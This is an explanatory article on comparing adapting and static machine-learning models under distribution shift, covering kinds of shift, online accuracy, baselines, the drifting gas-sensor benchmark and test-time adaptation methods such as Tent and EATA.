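# Adapting models versus static models under distribution shift: how accuracy is compared, and how to test whether the gain generalises

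## What does it mean to compare an adapting model with a static one?

In machine learning, a static (or frozen) model is one whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and stored state stay fixed after training. An adapting model keeps changing as it processes new data in use. Static deployment is the traditional arrangement, and it works well as long as the new data resemble the training data, but often they stop doing so. This difference between the training data and the data in use is called distribution shift, and it can make a good model inaccurate. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of data that change over the years, cites a system that estimated flu incidence from internet searches remarkably well in 2008, though in 2013 the same model put incidence at twice its true level.

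Researchers test whether adaptation helps by running an adapting model and a static one on the same data and subtracting one score from the other. The meaning of the difference depends on how the data changed, what the adapting model could learn from, which static model it was compared with, and which stretch of data the scores were averaged over.

### How the data can change

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) opens with a hypothetical hospital that trains a pneumonia classifier in August on the past year's chest X-rays, in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. For several months the classifier flags about 0.1% of new patients, but in one week in January it flags 5%. The classifier hasn't changed, so the X-rays must have, but the hospital can't tell from the number of flagged patients how the X-rays changed.

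Let x be the input (the X-ray) and y the label (pneumonia or not). Their joint distribution factors in two ways, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y), and the standard forms of shift differ in which factor changes.

In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, stays the same. The usual example at the hospital would be a new scanner that produces grainier images. For card-fraud detection, *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020) gives the example of shoppers whose habits change with the seasons while fraudsters keep using the same methods.

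In *label shift*, the class proportions p(y) change but the appearance of each class, p(x|y), stays the same. This happens when a winter outbreak makes pneumonia more common, and the effect on a frozen classifier can be large. Suppose, with invented figures, that a certain shadow appears in 60% of patients with pneumonia and 2% of those without it. If 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, a patient with the shadow has a 3% chance of having it. If 5% do, the chance is 61%. A frozen classifier that learned the 3% figure will therefore underestimate the chance of pneumonia in patients with the shadow during the outbreak.

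*Concept drift* is a change in the relation between input and label. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example that, after 2020, radiologists might read certain patchy opacities as COVID-19 pneumonia when they would earlier have labelled them bacterial. The outbreak also changed p(y|x), but only because the proportions changed, whereas in this example the meaning of the image changes. Data-stream researchers often use the term more loosely. Read and Žliobaitė (2022), in *Learning from Data Streams*, define concept drift as any unforeseeable change in p(x, y). The term has the narrow meaning from here on.

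The form of shift limits what any adapting model can do. Under label shift, unlabelled X-rays are enough to estimate the new share of pneumonia cases. Lipton, Wang and Smola do this by combining the frozen classifier's average output with a table of how often it mistakes each class for another, and solving a set of linear equations. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) describes a form of concept drift that leaves the distribution of the inputs unchanged. A model that learns from inputs alone cannot detect this drift or adapt to it. Real shifts often mix several forms, so we can seldom tell from a gain on one data set which form the method handled.

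### What adapts, and from which signal

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes all adaptation during use as an update to some writable state. The system uses its current state, the new inputs and any feedback to produce a new state for later predictions. The state can be all of the weights or a chosen few. It can also be the normalisation statistics, which are the running means and variances a network uses to rescale its internal signals. Another option is a context vector, a short list of numbers that the network receives alongside each input while its weights stay fixed. The state can also be a written memory, such as stored examples or notes on what worked last time.

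Not every change during use counts as adaptation. A language model builds up temporary internal values as it produces a sentence, and a system may spend more computing time on a hard problem. Niu and colleagues class neither as learning unless feedback alters a state that the deployed system reuses. They also exclude cases where engineers collect data during use for a later, separate training run. A context vector can be a borderline case. If it is only a by-product of reading the current input, the model counts as static here.

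The signal a model adapts from matters at least as much as the state. The most favourable signal is a label that arrives straight after each prediction. Kozyrskiy, Grachev and Camelo Guerrero (2026), in *Benchmarking Label-Revealed Online Updates for EEG BCI Decoding*, study models that guess from a person's brain activity which movement the person is imagining, and the true answer becomes available before the next trial. In most applications, labels arrive later. A lender, for example, learns whether a borrower defaults long after granting the loan. When labels are delayed, a model keeps training on data from past conditions, and *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (2023) found that models recovered later and more slowly after a shift as the delay grew.

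When no labels arrive, the model has to construct its own target from the inputs. For instance, it can make its predictions more confident, on the assumption that confident predictions are mostly right. Task feedback, such as whether a program runs, a robot reaches the door, or a user accepts an answer, lies between labels and self-constructed targets. It can be closer to the real goal than any target the model could construct, but it is often sparse and may come only at the end of a long episode.

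An adapting model's gain over a static one always includes the value of the signal it adapts to. A model that adapts using 10,000 fresh labels has information that the frozen model never had, so comparing the two measures the combined effect of the labels and the updating method.

### Online accuracy and the gain

An ordinary test gives a model a fixed set of items and counts the right answers. For an adapting model, the timing of each answer also matters, because the model may learn from an item it has just answered. Researchers usually test first and train afterwards. The model predicts item t, the researcher scores the prediction, and only then may the model learn from that item. Online accuracy is the average of a_t over all T items, where a_t is 1 if the prediction for item t is right and 0 if it is wrong. Data-stream researchers call this procedure prequential evaluation.

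Now run the static model over the same items and call its scores s_t. The gain is

G = (1/T) Σ (a_t − s_t),

with the sum running from t = 1 to T. Since both models face the same items, a run of easy ones lifts both scores and cancels out. So do all the items on which both are right or both are wrong. If the adapting model alone is right on b items and the static model alone is right on c, then G = (b − c)/T. A gain of 7 points can therefore mean that adaptation fixed 7% of the answers and broke none, or that it fixed 20% and broke 13%. To a user who relied on the broken answers these are very different systems.

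The brain-signal benchmark illustrates the formula. On a data set with nine participants and 288 scored trials each, the best of the seven decoders reached 68.9% when frozen and 76.7% when the researchers refitted it after every revealed label. This gain of 7.8 points is about 22 more correct trials for the average participant. The gap widened as labels accumulated, and over the last 25 trials the scores were 64.4% and 76.0%, a gain of 11.6 points. The sample is small, however, and after correction for multiple tests the p-value was 0.059 for the whole stream and 0.046 for the last 25 trials. Only the second is below the usual 5% threshold, although both summarise the same run.

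### Which rival?

The simplest baseline for an adapting model is a model that is never updated after launch. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, train such a model on loans issued before 2010 and leave it unchanged through 2018. A gain over this baseline shows that updating is better than doing nothing. Such a gain is easy to achieve when the shift is strong, and many owners of real systems would intervene before performance fell that far.

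They commonly retrain at intervals. Rahman and Tabassum also test this approach, refitting the model each year on the previous three years of loans. Comparing an adapting model with one retrained on the same data addresses a narrower and more practical question, whether continuous updating is better than periodic retraining. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) treats the schedule as a trade-off between the cost of retraining and the cost of the mistakes that a stale model makes. Rahman and Tabassum assign a cost of 5 units to each retraining, which totals 45 over nine years, compared with zero for the frozen model.

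The choice between these two baselines can determine the conclusion. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) reports 3,933 simulations on one synthetic and two real data sets, with shifts injected at known points. Some models learned from every labelled item, and others stayed frozen between full retrainings. For the frozen models, the choice of retraining policy changed accuracy after the shift by 15 to 55 points. For the models that learned from every item, adding full retraining made no practical difference in any of 54 comparisons. The study covers only a simple linear classifier with immediate labels, so I wouldn't apply the figures to large networks.

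Comparing an adapting model only with one that is never retrained may overstate the benefit of adaptation, because retraining on a fixed schedule could have recovered some of the same accuracy.

The retrained baseline also needs enough data. On another of the brain-signal data sets, Kozyrskiy and colleagues refitted their seven decoders on only the latest 100 trials, and all of them did worse than their frozen versions; the best fell from 79% to 61%. Outperforming a baseline retrained on so few trials would be weak evidence in favour of an adapting model.

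A third baseline also adapts, but resets to its original weights at fixed intervals. *RDumb* (2023) introduced this baseline for models that learn from unlabelled images. Because the reset model also adjusts to recent data, a gain over it isolates the value of what the adapting model accumulates beyond one interval. If the two are equally accurate, short-term adjustment explains the whole benefit of adapting. Resetting also limits the damage from a bad update, so a continuously adapting model can easily be less accurate than the reset model and still beat the frozen one.

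### One pair of models, two signs

An invented example shows how much the comparison depends on the choice of data. Conditions drift steadily from the training data over four equal periods, and the two models score as follows.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static model | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 75% |
| Adapting model | 89% | 84% | 80% | 77% | 82.5% |
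| Gain (points) | −1 | +4 | +10 | +17 | +7.5 |

Averaged over the four periods, the adapting model's gain over the static one is 7.5 points. The first period alone would have shown a loss of 1 point. Comparing the models at their worst, a measure that Yao and colleagues report alongside the average, would have shown a gain of 17 points. If the baseline had instead been a model retrained at intervals, and it had averaged 82% over the same periods, the gain would have been half a point.

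Then the original conditions return. The static model hasn't changed, so it scores 90% again. The adapting model has overwritten part of what it learned earlier and scores 82%, 8 points lower. Including this as a fifth period reduces the average gain to 4.4 points. If the old conditions lasted for four periods and the adapting model stayed at 82%, the average over all eight would be slightly negative. A real adapting model would probably relearn some of what it had lost, so the example likely overstates the loss, but whether the average gain is positive or negative still depends on which data are included.

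Such losses occur in practice. *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2022) reports that a common method of learning from unlabelled, corrupted images lowered accuracy on clean ones, and lowered it further without resets. *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* (Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) describes a classifier of landmark photographs that reached 82% online accuracy but scored only 5% at the end of the stream, when tested on unseen images from the whole period. The order of the photographs had inflated the online figure. The return of old conditions can also make a static system look better than it is. *How to Train Your Filter* (2026) tested learned filters, which use a trained model to check quickly whether an item belongs to a set. Without retraining, they did best at the start and end of the run, when the data matched the original set. In between,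 their false-positive rates were sometimes about 1,000 times that of an adaptive filter.

The loss of accuracy on old data matters more when the original conditions will return, as they do with seasons, than when the change is permanent, as with a worn sensor. If researchers report the gain on the stream along with both models' scores under the original conditions, readers can judge whether the loss matters for their own application.

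### Helping here and helping elsewhere

A positive G, with a suitable margin of error, supports the claim that adaptation helped on this stream. The claim that it will help on other streams needs separate evidence. This broader claim is about the average and spread of gains G_1 to G_K, measured on K separate streams that were not used to design or tune the method. A million items from one hospital can be enough to estimate that hospital's gain to within a fraction of a point, but they count as only one observation about hospitals in general.

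In the brain-signal benchmark, updating the model sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. On the two largest imagined-movement data sets, updating beat the frozen model in 13 of 14 combinations of decoder and data set, though that count uses the best of three updating schemes, chosen after the fact. On the smallest data set, with 20 trials per class, refitting after every label made four of the seven decoders worse. One of those four, which had gained 7.8 points on the nine-person data set, fell from 60% to 52%.

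## What does a complete comparison look like? The case of drifting gas sensors

An electronic nose is an array of chemical sensors connected to a classifier that identifies gases. In the metal-oxide type, contact with a gas changes the electrical resistance of each sensor, and the classifier learns which pattern of changes belongs to which gas. The gases also leave lasting changes in the sensors, so the same gas may produce a different pattern a year later. This sensor drift changes p(x|y), the distribution of sensor readings x for each gas y.

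In *Using context to adapt to sensor drift*, Warner, Devaraj and Miikkulainen (2020) tested whether a neural network is more accurate under drift when it also receives a summary of how the sensors have changed so far. The summary raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points on average. The study is small enough to follow from the sensor recordings to the margin of error, and its published figures can be used for a second test that the paper doesn't include.

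### Three years of recordings from one array

The data come from Vergara's *Gas Sensor Array Drift Dataset* (2012), which contains 13,910 recordings made at the University of California San Diego. For each recording, a computer-controlled system exposed 16 sensors to one of six gases (ammonia, acetaldehyde, acetone, ethylene, ethanol or toluene) at a concentration between 5 and 1,000 parts per million. Eight numbers summarise each sensor's response, so a classifier receives 128 numbers per recording. Two of the eight describe how far the resistance moved, and six describe how it rose and fell.

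The recordings span 36 months and are divided into ten periods of very uneven size. Zheng and Paiva (2021), in *Assessing Machine Learning Approaches to Address IoT Sensor Drift*, count 3,613 recordings in period 7, which covers one month, and 161 in period 4, which covers two. The recordings also have gaps, including the five months before period 10, which consists of month 36 alone.

Within any one period, the gases are easy to tell apart. Vergara's page lists the accuracy of classifiers trained on part of a period and tested on the rest of it. For periods 1 to 9, this accuracy is between 98.9% and 100%. So when a classifier trained on earlier periods scores 80% on a later one, differences between the periods probably cause most of its errors.

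That difference comes partly from ageing sensors and partly from a change in the mix of gases. The 2024 paper *Unsupervised Attention-Based Multi-Source Domain Adaptation Framework for Drift Compensation* tabulates the recordings of each gas. Ethylene accounts for 29 of the 2,300 recordings in period 6 and 744 of the 3,613 in period 7, a rise from about 1% to 21%. Label shift therefore accompanies the sensor drift, and a gain on these data could come partly from handling the new proportions.

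The laboratory kept most other conditions constant. Fonollosa, Rodríguez-Luján and Huerta (2015), in *Chemical gas sensor array dataset*, describe an array of four commercial sensor types, with four copies of each, operated under tightly controlled conditions. *AutoML for Multi-Class Anomaly Compensation of Sensor Drift* (2025) reports a 60 ml test chamber, synthetic dry air as the background gas, and humidity of 10% at about 25 °C. The constant conditions make the drift easier to study, but a sensor in a factory or on a street would also be exposed to changing weather and mixtures of gases.

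### Two networks with the same history

Warner and colleagues classified five of the six gases, leaving out toluene because periods 3, 4 and 5 contain no recordings of it. For each period T from 3 to 10, they trained their networks on periods 1 to T−1 and tested them on period T, so the training history grew from two periods to nine.

The network without context is a feedforward network. The 128 numbers pass through layers that each compute weighted sums of the previous layer's output, and the last layer assigns a probability to each gas. The network classifies each recording separately. Data from earlier periods affect its output only through the weights, so training has to fit one rule to all of those periods.

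The network with context adds a recurrent pathway, which reads a sequence of labelled recordings from earlier periods before the network classifies a new one. A recurrent pathway takes in one item at a time and updates an internal state:

h_k = g(h_{k−1}, s_k),

where s_k is the k-th item in the sequence and h_k is the state after reading it. The state after the last item is the context, c. The classifying pathway receives c together with the new recording x, so this network computes f(x, c) where the other computes f(x). Training adjusts f and g together, and the recurrent pathway learns to keep whatever in the history helps to identify the gas. Suppose that the pattern for ethanol has moved in one direction over six periods. The context could carry this information, and the network could then expect the pattern to have moved further by the seventh.

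The baseline in this comparison is a retrained model, and a fairly strong one. Before each test, the researchers retrained both networks on all the labels collected up to that point, and neither network learned during the test period. The difference between them therefore measures what context adds to regular retraining. The study does not report the gain over a network frozen after period 1.

### How large the gain was

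The table gives the accuracies for each period. The counts of recordings are those of Zheng and Paiva and include toluene.

| Period | Months | Recordings | Without context | With context | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11–13 | 1,586 | 88.1% | 88.2% | +0.1 |
| 4 | 14–15 | 161 | 87.5% | 86.9% | −0.6 |
| 5 | 16 | 197 | 97.4% | 97.5% | +0.1 |
| 6 | 17–20 | 2,300 | 95.9% | 94.7% | −1.2 |
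| 7 | 21 | 3,613 | 79.2% | 82.0% | +2.8 |
| 8 | 22–23 | 294 | 83.9% | 86.4% | +2.5 |
| 9 | 24, 30 | 470 | 89.6% | 93.9% | +4.3 |
| 10 | 36 | 3,600 | 73.7% | 76.3% | +2.6 |
| Mean | | | 86.9% | 88.2% | +1.3 |

One sentence in the paper contradicts the paper's table on periods 7, 9 and 10. The table is more reliable because its entries reproduce the reported averages.

The average gives each period the same weight, so the 161 recordings of period 4 count as much as the 3,613 of period 7. Weighting periods by their number of recordings would raise the gain to about 1.6 points. That weighting suits an operator who wants to know how many gases the system will misidentify, whereas equal weights are more natural for judging how the method handles a typical stretch of drift.

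Warner and colleagues also tested two ensembles, which combine the votes of classifiers trained on separate earlier periods. The ensembles averaged 84.0% and 76.4%, so the network with context led them by 4.2 and 11.8 points. Most of that lead came from something other than context, because the plain feedforward network also beat the ensembles, by 2.9 and 10.5 points. Without the feedforward network in the comparison, a reader might have credited context with the whole lead.

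The recurrent pathway also makes the network larger, which alone could make it more accurate. To check this, the researchers enlarged the network without context to 14,429 weights, about as many as the network with context. The enlarged network was not significantly better than the original. Size therefore probably does not explain the gain, although this check could miss an effect of about one point.

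The gains came late in the sequence. The network with context was on average 0.4 points worse over periods 3 to 6 and about 3 points better over periods 7 to 10. The recurrent pathway may need several periods of history before it can detect a trend. The late periods could also simply have had more errors left to correct, since the network without context already scored above 95% in periods 5 and 6. The published runs can't separate these explanations, because the amount of history and the age of the sensors increase together. Testing on period 10 with three, six and nine periods of history would help separate them. Splitting the results at period 7 is also a choice made after seeing them, so the 3-point gain is weaker evidence than the overall gain of 1.3 points.

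### Thirty retrainings, eight periods

A neural network starts training from random weights, so two runs on identical data end with slightly different accuracies. Warner and colleagues therefore trained each network 30 times. The repeated runs guard against mistaking a lucky run for a better method, but they can't show how the gain varies from one drift to another.

To see why, write the gain in period k and training run r as

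g_kr = μ + d_k + e_kr.

Here μ is the average gain over all the drifts to which the claim should apply, d_k is the amount by which period k departs from that average, and e_kr is the noise of a single training run. If the periods are independent, the average over K periods and R runs has the variance

σ_d²/K + σ_e²/(KR),

where σ_d² is the variance between periods and σ_e² the variance between runs. More runs shrink only the second term. With 3,000 runs in place of 30, the researchers would know almost exactly how much context helped in these eight periods, and they would still have only eight periods from which to judge the next one.

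A test of the broader claim has to treat each period as one observation. The following calculation is not in the paper and uses only the eight gains in the table. Their mean is 1.3 points and their standard deviation is 2.0 points. The standard error is therefore 2.0/√8, or 0.7 points, which gives a t of about 1.9 with 7 degrees of freedom. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to +3.0 points, and the two-sided p-value is about 0.10.

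These figures suggest a benefit but don't establish one. The interval includes zero, and without period 9 the mean gain falls to 0.9 points. A one-sided test, which checks only for improvement, would give a p-value just below 0.05, so whether the result counts as significant at the usual threshold would depend on which test the researchers had chosen beforehand. The interval is also for the average gain, and the gain in a single new period could easily fall outside it.

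The true uncertainty is probably larger still, because the eight results are not independent. All eight training sets contain periods 1 and 2, and the training set for period 10 contains everything used for period 9 plus one more period. All eight results also come from the same 16 ageing sensors. If a peculiarity of this array favours the network with context in period 8, it may well do so in periods 9 and 10 too, which would make the effective number of observations smaller than eight.

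### What one ageing array cannot show

The paper's abstract presents the system as an automatic alternative to frequent recalibration with additional data. But in the experiment, the network needs labelled recordings from every earlier period, both for retraining and for the sequence that the recurrent pathway reads. For the test on period 10, the full data set contains 10,310 labelled recordings from earlier periods. To obtain them, an operator would have to keep exposing the array to known gases, which is itself recalibration. The experiment does show that the networks can operate through a new period without labels from it.

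All the recordings also come from one array. A second array of the same sensors might age in another direction or at another speed, and the data give no estimate of how much the gain would vary between arrays. No period repeats earlier conditions, so the comparison does not show whether the network with context would recognise a sensor state it had seen before, or would do worse there than the network it was compared with.

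Warner and colleagues expect context to be most useful in that situation, for example when temperature, humidity or human activity follows a cycle. They propose tests on longer recordings and in environments with cyclical patterns, but the abstract of their April 2024 revision still describes an evaluation on one gas-sensor data set. *Generalization of Agent Behavior through Explicit Representation of Context* (2020), from Miikkulainen's group, applied the same division between context and skill to harder versions of two video games, Flappy Bird and LunarLander, and to a driving simulator. The agents could then handle a wider range of unseen situations. This supports the general idea, but simulated games provide little evidence about how a chemical sensor ages.

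### The same sensors without new labels

Zheng and Paiva of ExxonMobil used the same recordings under a stricter condition. They argued that an operator of thousands of cheap sensors will have true labels only during an initial calibration. They therefore trained a logistic regression classifier, a simple linear model, on the 445 recordings of period 1 and used the later labels only to score the results. Their baseline was a frozen model, which the study by Warner and colleagues lacks.

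They compared it with three published methods of adapting to unlabelled data. In self-training, the classifier labels new recordings, adds those it labelled most confidently to the training set, and retrains. Domain regularised component analysis (DRCA) uses a linear transformation to remove the direction in which the average recording has moved since calibration. Local discriminant subspace projection (LDSP) does the same but also uses the labels from period 1 to keep recordings of different gases apart.

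The frozen classifier lost much of its accuracy over time, as expected. Self-training did even worse, although Zheng and Paiva retrained the classifier only on predictions with a confidence of at least 0.99. Many wrong predictions also had high confidence, and retraining on them reinforced the errors. DRCA and LDSP were much more accurate than the frozen classifier, especially in periods 5 to 7.

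Zheng and Paiva then tried a much simpler method, centring, which subtracts each period's average from that period's data. This kept accuracy at 70–75% up to period 6, and in periods 4 to 7 it beat both of the more elaborate methods. After period 7 it did much worse. Centring relies on the average moving only because the sensors drift, but the average also moves when the mix of gases changes, as it did when the share of ethylene rose in period 7. Centring was still the best method in that period, so the changing mix can't fully explain why it failed later.

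Even these results are somewhat optimistic. DRCA and LDSP have settings that strongly affect their accuracy, and Zheng and Paiva chose the values with the best average accuracy over the test periods. As they acknowledge, this requires test-period labels, which the operator is supposed to lack. Extreme values also caused trouble, because methods that rely on averages and covariances are vulnerable to outliers. After the researchers scaled every feature to lie between 0 and 1 in period 1, values in period 2 ranged from −57.8 to 2,624.

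Comparing the study with the earlier table suggests how much the labels improve accuracy. Over periods 3 to 6, the retrained network without context scored between 87.5% and 97.4%, at least 12 points more than centring. The comparison is rough, since one study used a neural network on five gases and the other a linear model on six. But the gap is about ten times the average gain from context. Whether to pay for fresh labels would probably matter far more to an operator of such an array than whether to add a recurrent pathway.

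### Newer methods and newer recordings

Researchers still use the 2012 recordings as a benchmark. Lin and Zhan (2025), in *Sensor Drift Compensation in Electronic-Nose-Based Gas Recognition Using Knowledge Distillation*, argue that earlier studies of these data often lacked sound statistical validation. They also warn that drift compensation can remove real differences between the gases along with the drift. Their method uses knowledge distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs. They compare it with DRCA and with a combination of both methods.

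They run the comparison in both settings described above: training once on period 1 to predict all the others, and training on every earlier period to predict the next. This is an improvement because readers can see whether a method's advantage depends on a steady supply of labels. For their statistics, they repeat each test on 30 random partitions of the test data, which shows how much the result depends on which recordings are in the test set. But all the partitions come from the same ten periods, so, like the 30 retrainings, they don't measure how much the result varies from one drift to another.

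Other recent work tries to adapt without labels or a whole period of data. Centring and DRCA both need a collection of recordings from the new period before they can correct any of them, which is awkward for a small device that must answer at once. *Sensor Drift Compensation via Olfactory system and Reservoir Computing* (Dong, Li and Yajima, 2026) reviews 22 earlier methods and finds that the few able to learn from one unlabelled recording at a time adapt only the classifier. The system it proposes also adapts the features that the classifier receives. It uses a spiking neural network, in which units communicate through brief pulses and the timing of the pulses on either side of a connection strengthens or weakens it.

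The classifier in this system starts from labelled data. After that, the output unit that wins the competition for a new recording supplies the label for the next update. Dong and colleagues report a clear improvement over their baselines in simulations that include gradual drift, random drift, abrupt changes and failed sensors, which is more informative than testing one kind of change. However, the winning unit can be wrong, and updating on its label then risks the same failure that self-training showed in the study by Zheng and Paiva. A long run alongside the frozen classifier would show whether the timing-based rule avoids this problem.

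Researchers have followed few sensor arrays for long periods, and better methods can't make up for that. Wörner, Eimler and Pein-Hackelbusch (2025), in *Long-term drift behavior in metal oxide gas sensor arrays*, note that few drift data sets exist and that some are outdated or poorly documented. They add one with 700 recordings of three substances, made over 12 months with a commercial electronic nose of 62 sensors. Because the device and substances differ from those in the 2012 data, a method developed on the 2012 data could be tested on drift that played no part in its design. *Lab Calibrations of MOS Gas Sensors*, from Saarland University, covers two sensors that researchers calibrated twice, a year apart. A researcher could develop a correction on one sensor and test it on the other, but would learn little about how the drift progressed during the year.

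Some data sets that papers describe as drift would not serve this purpose. *A Universal and Robust Framework for Multiple Gas Recognition* (2025) uses "drift" for recordings taken at increasing distances from the gas source, where the signal weakens even if the sensors have not aged. The order of recording also matters, since *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations* (2021) found that the sensors' baseline alone was enough to identify the gases in a separate wind-tunnel data set from 2013.

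## How do models adapt without labels, and does the gain last?

Replacing an image classifier's stored normalisation statistics with statistics from the new images corrects part of a shift without labels. This is similar to centring, which helped for a while on the drifting gas sensors. The best-known methods of test-time adaptation, which update a trained model during use from unlabelled inputs alone, begin with this correction and add a learning rule. These methods can raise accuracy by more than 20 points on a few thousand corrupted images, but some end up far less accurate than the original static network on streams of several million images.

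### New statistics for each batch

A batch-normalisation layer converts each internal signal x to z = (x − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the signal's mean and standard deviation. It then outputs γz + β, where γ and β are a scale and a shift learned in training. A static network uses the μ and σ of its training images. Suppose a signal had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 on clear training photographs, and fog reduces these to 1 and 0.5. A value of 1.5 is then high for a foggy photograph. With the stored statistics it becomes (1.5 − 2)/1 = −0.5, so later layers receive it as a below-average value. With the statistics of the foggy photographs it becomes (1.5 − 1)/0.5 = 1.

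Normalisation adaptation recomputes μ and σ from each incoming batch, often of 64 to 200 images, and changes nothing else. An unusual batch therefore can't affect how the network handles the next one. Like centring, the method can fail when the mix of classes changes.

### Learning from confidence

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, added a learning step that makes predictions more confident, since confident ones are more often right. Tent measures uncertainty by entropy,

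H(y) = −Σ y_c log y_c,

where y_c is the probability the network assigns to class c and the sum runs over all classes. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and it is highest when all classes are equally likely.

Suppose a network gives an image a probability of 0.6 for dog, 0.3 for wolf and 0.1 for fox. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90. If an update changes the probabilities to 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, the entropy falls to 0.61, whatever the image shows. The update makes the network more confident in the correct answer if the image shows a dog, but halves the probability of the correct answer if it shows a wolf.

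For each batch, Tent re-estimates μ and σ, makes its predictions and averages their entropy. It then moves γ and β one small step in the direction that lowers this average, which affects predictions only on later batches. γ and β make up less than 1% of the network's parameters.

Wang and colleagues tested Tent on CIFAR-10-C, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes with artificial corruptions such as noise, blur and fog. On the most heavily corrupted images, a static network scored 59.2%, new statistics alone raised this to 82.7%, and Tent reached 85.7%. Tent could adapt to all the images before predicting, so its score isn't an online accuracy. On one harder shift, where a network trained on handwritten digits had to identify house numbers in street photographs, Tent reduced accuracy from 28.7% to 20.2%.

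### Why entropy can fall while errors grow

A network can reduce the entropy of a single prediction to zero by assigning all the probability to the class it already ranks highest. Tent averages entropy over a batch and adjusts only parameters that all images share, which makes this shortcut harder but still possible. For two images from different classes, predictions of (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99) have an average entropy of 0.056. Predicting (0.99, 0.01) for both gives the same average, but one answer must then be wrong. With 1,000 equally common classes, a network that confidently classified every image as a dog would make predictions with almost no entropy but be only 0.1% accurate.

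Sharing the parameters can even speed up the decline. Suppose noise leads the network to predict "dog" slightly too often. The next update then strengthens the signals that favour dog. Because γ and β act on every image, the network predicts dog even more often in the following batch, and the update after that reinforces the bias again. Tent's objective uses no labels, so nothing in it stops this loop. An adapting model has collapsed once it becomes less accurate than its static counterpart. In the extreme case, it predicts the same class for every image.

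*RDumb* reproduces the pattern in a model small enough to inspect. Two classes of points differ along one direction, and the corruption adds noise mostly at right angles to it. Tent can change only how strongly the model weighs its two inputs. When the noise had a variance of 4 in its main direction, accuracy rose and stayed high. At a variance of 25, accuracy rose and then fell while entropy kept falling, because the model could become even more confident by relying on the noisy direction.

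Larger networks go through the same two phases. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) ran Tent on a ResNet-50, a standard image network, for 50,000 steps on many sets of corrupted images. The network's embeddings, the lists of numbers from which its last layer chooses a class, formed tighter clusters in both phases. At first the clusters stayed close to where the embeddings of each class's training images had been, and accuracy rose. Later, accuracy fell as the clusters moved away. In this later phase, the increase in distance had a correlation of −0.79 with the change in accuracy.

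Another experiment by Press and colleagues casts doubt on the original explanation of why Tent works. They removed every image that the network initially classified correctly, adapted the network on the rest, and measured its accuracy on separate images. Accuracy rose by 10.5 points, compared with 12.4 when they removed nothing. It still rose by 7.9 points when they removed every image whose true class was among the network's top ten predictions. Making correct answers more confident therefore can't be the main source of the improvement. The clustering seems to matter more, which would also explain why the improvement depends on where the clusters end up.

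### Filters, teachers and restored weights

Later methods also learn from the network's own predictions but try to limit the damage. *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* introduces efficient anti-forgetting test-time adaptation (EATA), which excludes from learning any image whose prediction has an entropy H above a threshold E₀. The threshold is usually 0.4 times the natural logarithm of the number of classes, which gives 2.76 for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each image below the threshold receives the weight e^(E₀ − H), which is about 7.4 for an entropy of 0.76 and 1.1 for an entropy of 2.66.

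The paper supports this rule with a test on noisy ImageNet photographs, where also adapting on the most uncertain images reduced accuracy. But the removal experiment by Press and colleagues suggests that ranking images by entropy is too simple, because the images that remained were more uncertain on average and still produced most of the gain.

EATA also skips images for which the network's output is too similar to a running average of its earlier outputs, because they would add little new information. If the network has been predicting "dog" too often, the average shifts towards "dog" and the filter excludes further images predicted as "dog", which should slow the loop described above. Finally, EATA adds a penalty, Σ ω_i(θ_i − θ_i⁰)², for moving each adjustable parameter θ_i away from its original value θ_i⁰. The factor ω_i is larger for parameters that matter more on ordinary images. The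 version without this penalty is called ETA.

Continual test-time adaptation (CoTTA), from 2022, uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. For each batch, the teacher classifies several altered versions of each image, and the student learns to match the average of those predictions. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, so a single bad update barely changes them. After every step, CoTTA also returns a random 0.1% of the weights to their original values. Each weight is therefore restored once every 1,000 steps on average, but at any moment most of the other weights still carry their accumulated changes.

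In their survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026) warn that such methods can accumulate errors and make the model forget what it learned before deployment. CoTTA addresses both problems, while EATA's penalty mainly limits forgetting. The survey covers only covariate shift, and nearly all the results below also concern this kind of shift.

### The gain after fifty updates

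*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) compares a static network with three adapting versions on all of CIFAR-10-C. The benchmark has 15 corruptions at five levels of severity, or 75 conditions of 10,000 images each. Every condition started with a fresh copy of the network and used batches of 200, so each copy made at most 50 updates. The table gives the average accuracy at three of the five severities.

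| Severity | Static | New statistics only | Tent | EATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.90% | 90.37% | 90.87% | 90.41% |
| 3 | 74.92% | 86.50% | 87.55% | 86.55% |
| 5 | 56.49% | 79.56% | 81.42% | 79.69% |

Tent gained 4.0 points at the lowest severity and 24.9 at the highest. New statistics alone produced 23.1 of those 24.9 points, so Tent's learning step added less than 2. New statistics also produced most of the gain over all 75 conditions, 12.2 of Tent's 13.3 points.

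The gain also varied widely around this average, depending on the corruption. Tent gained 28 points on noise and 15 on blur, but only 5 on weather effects such as snow and fog, where the static network was often still accurate. On impulse noise at the highest severity, Tent raised accuracy from 27% to 67%.

Tent was less accurate than the static network in 6 of the 75 conditions, and new statistics and EATA were each less accurate than it in 7. Nearly all of these were mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus, on which the static network already scored 90% or more. The losses were small. Tent lost 1.1 points on the mildest change in brightness, and new statistics lost 0.8.

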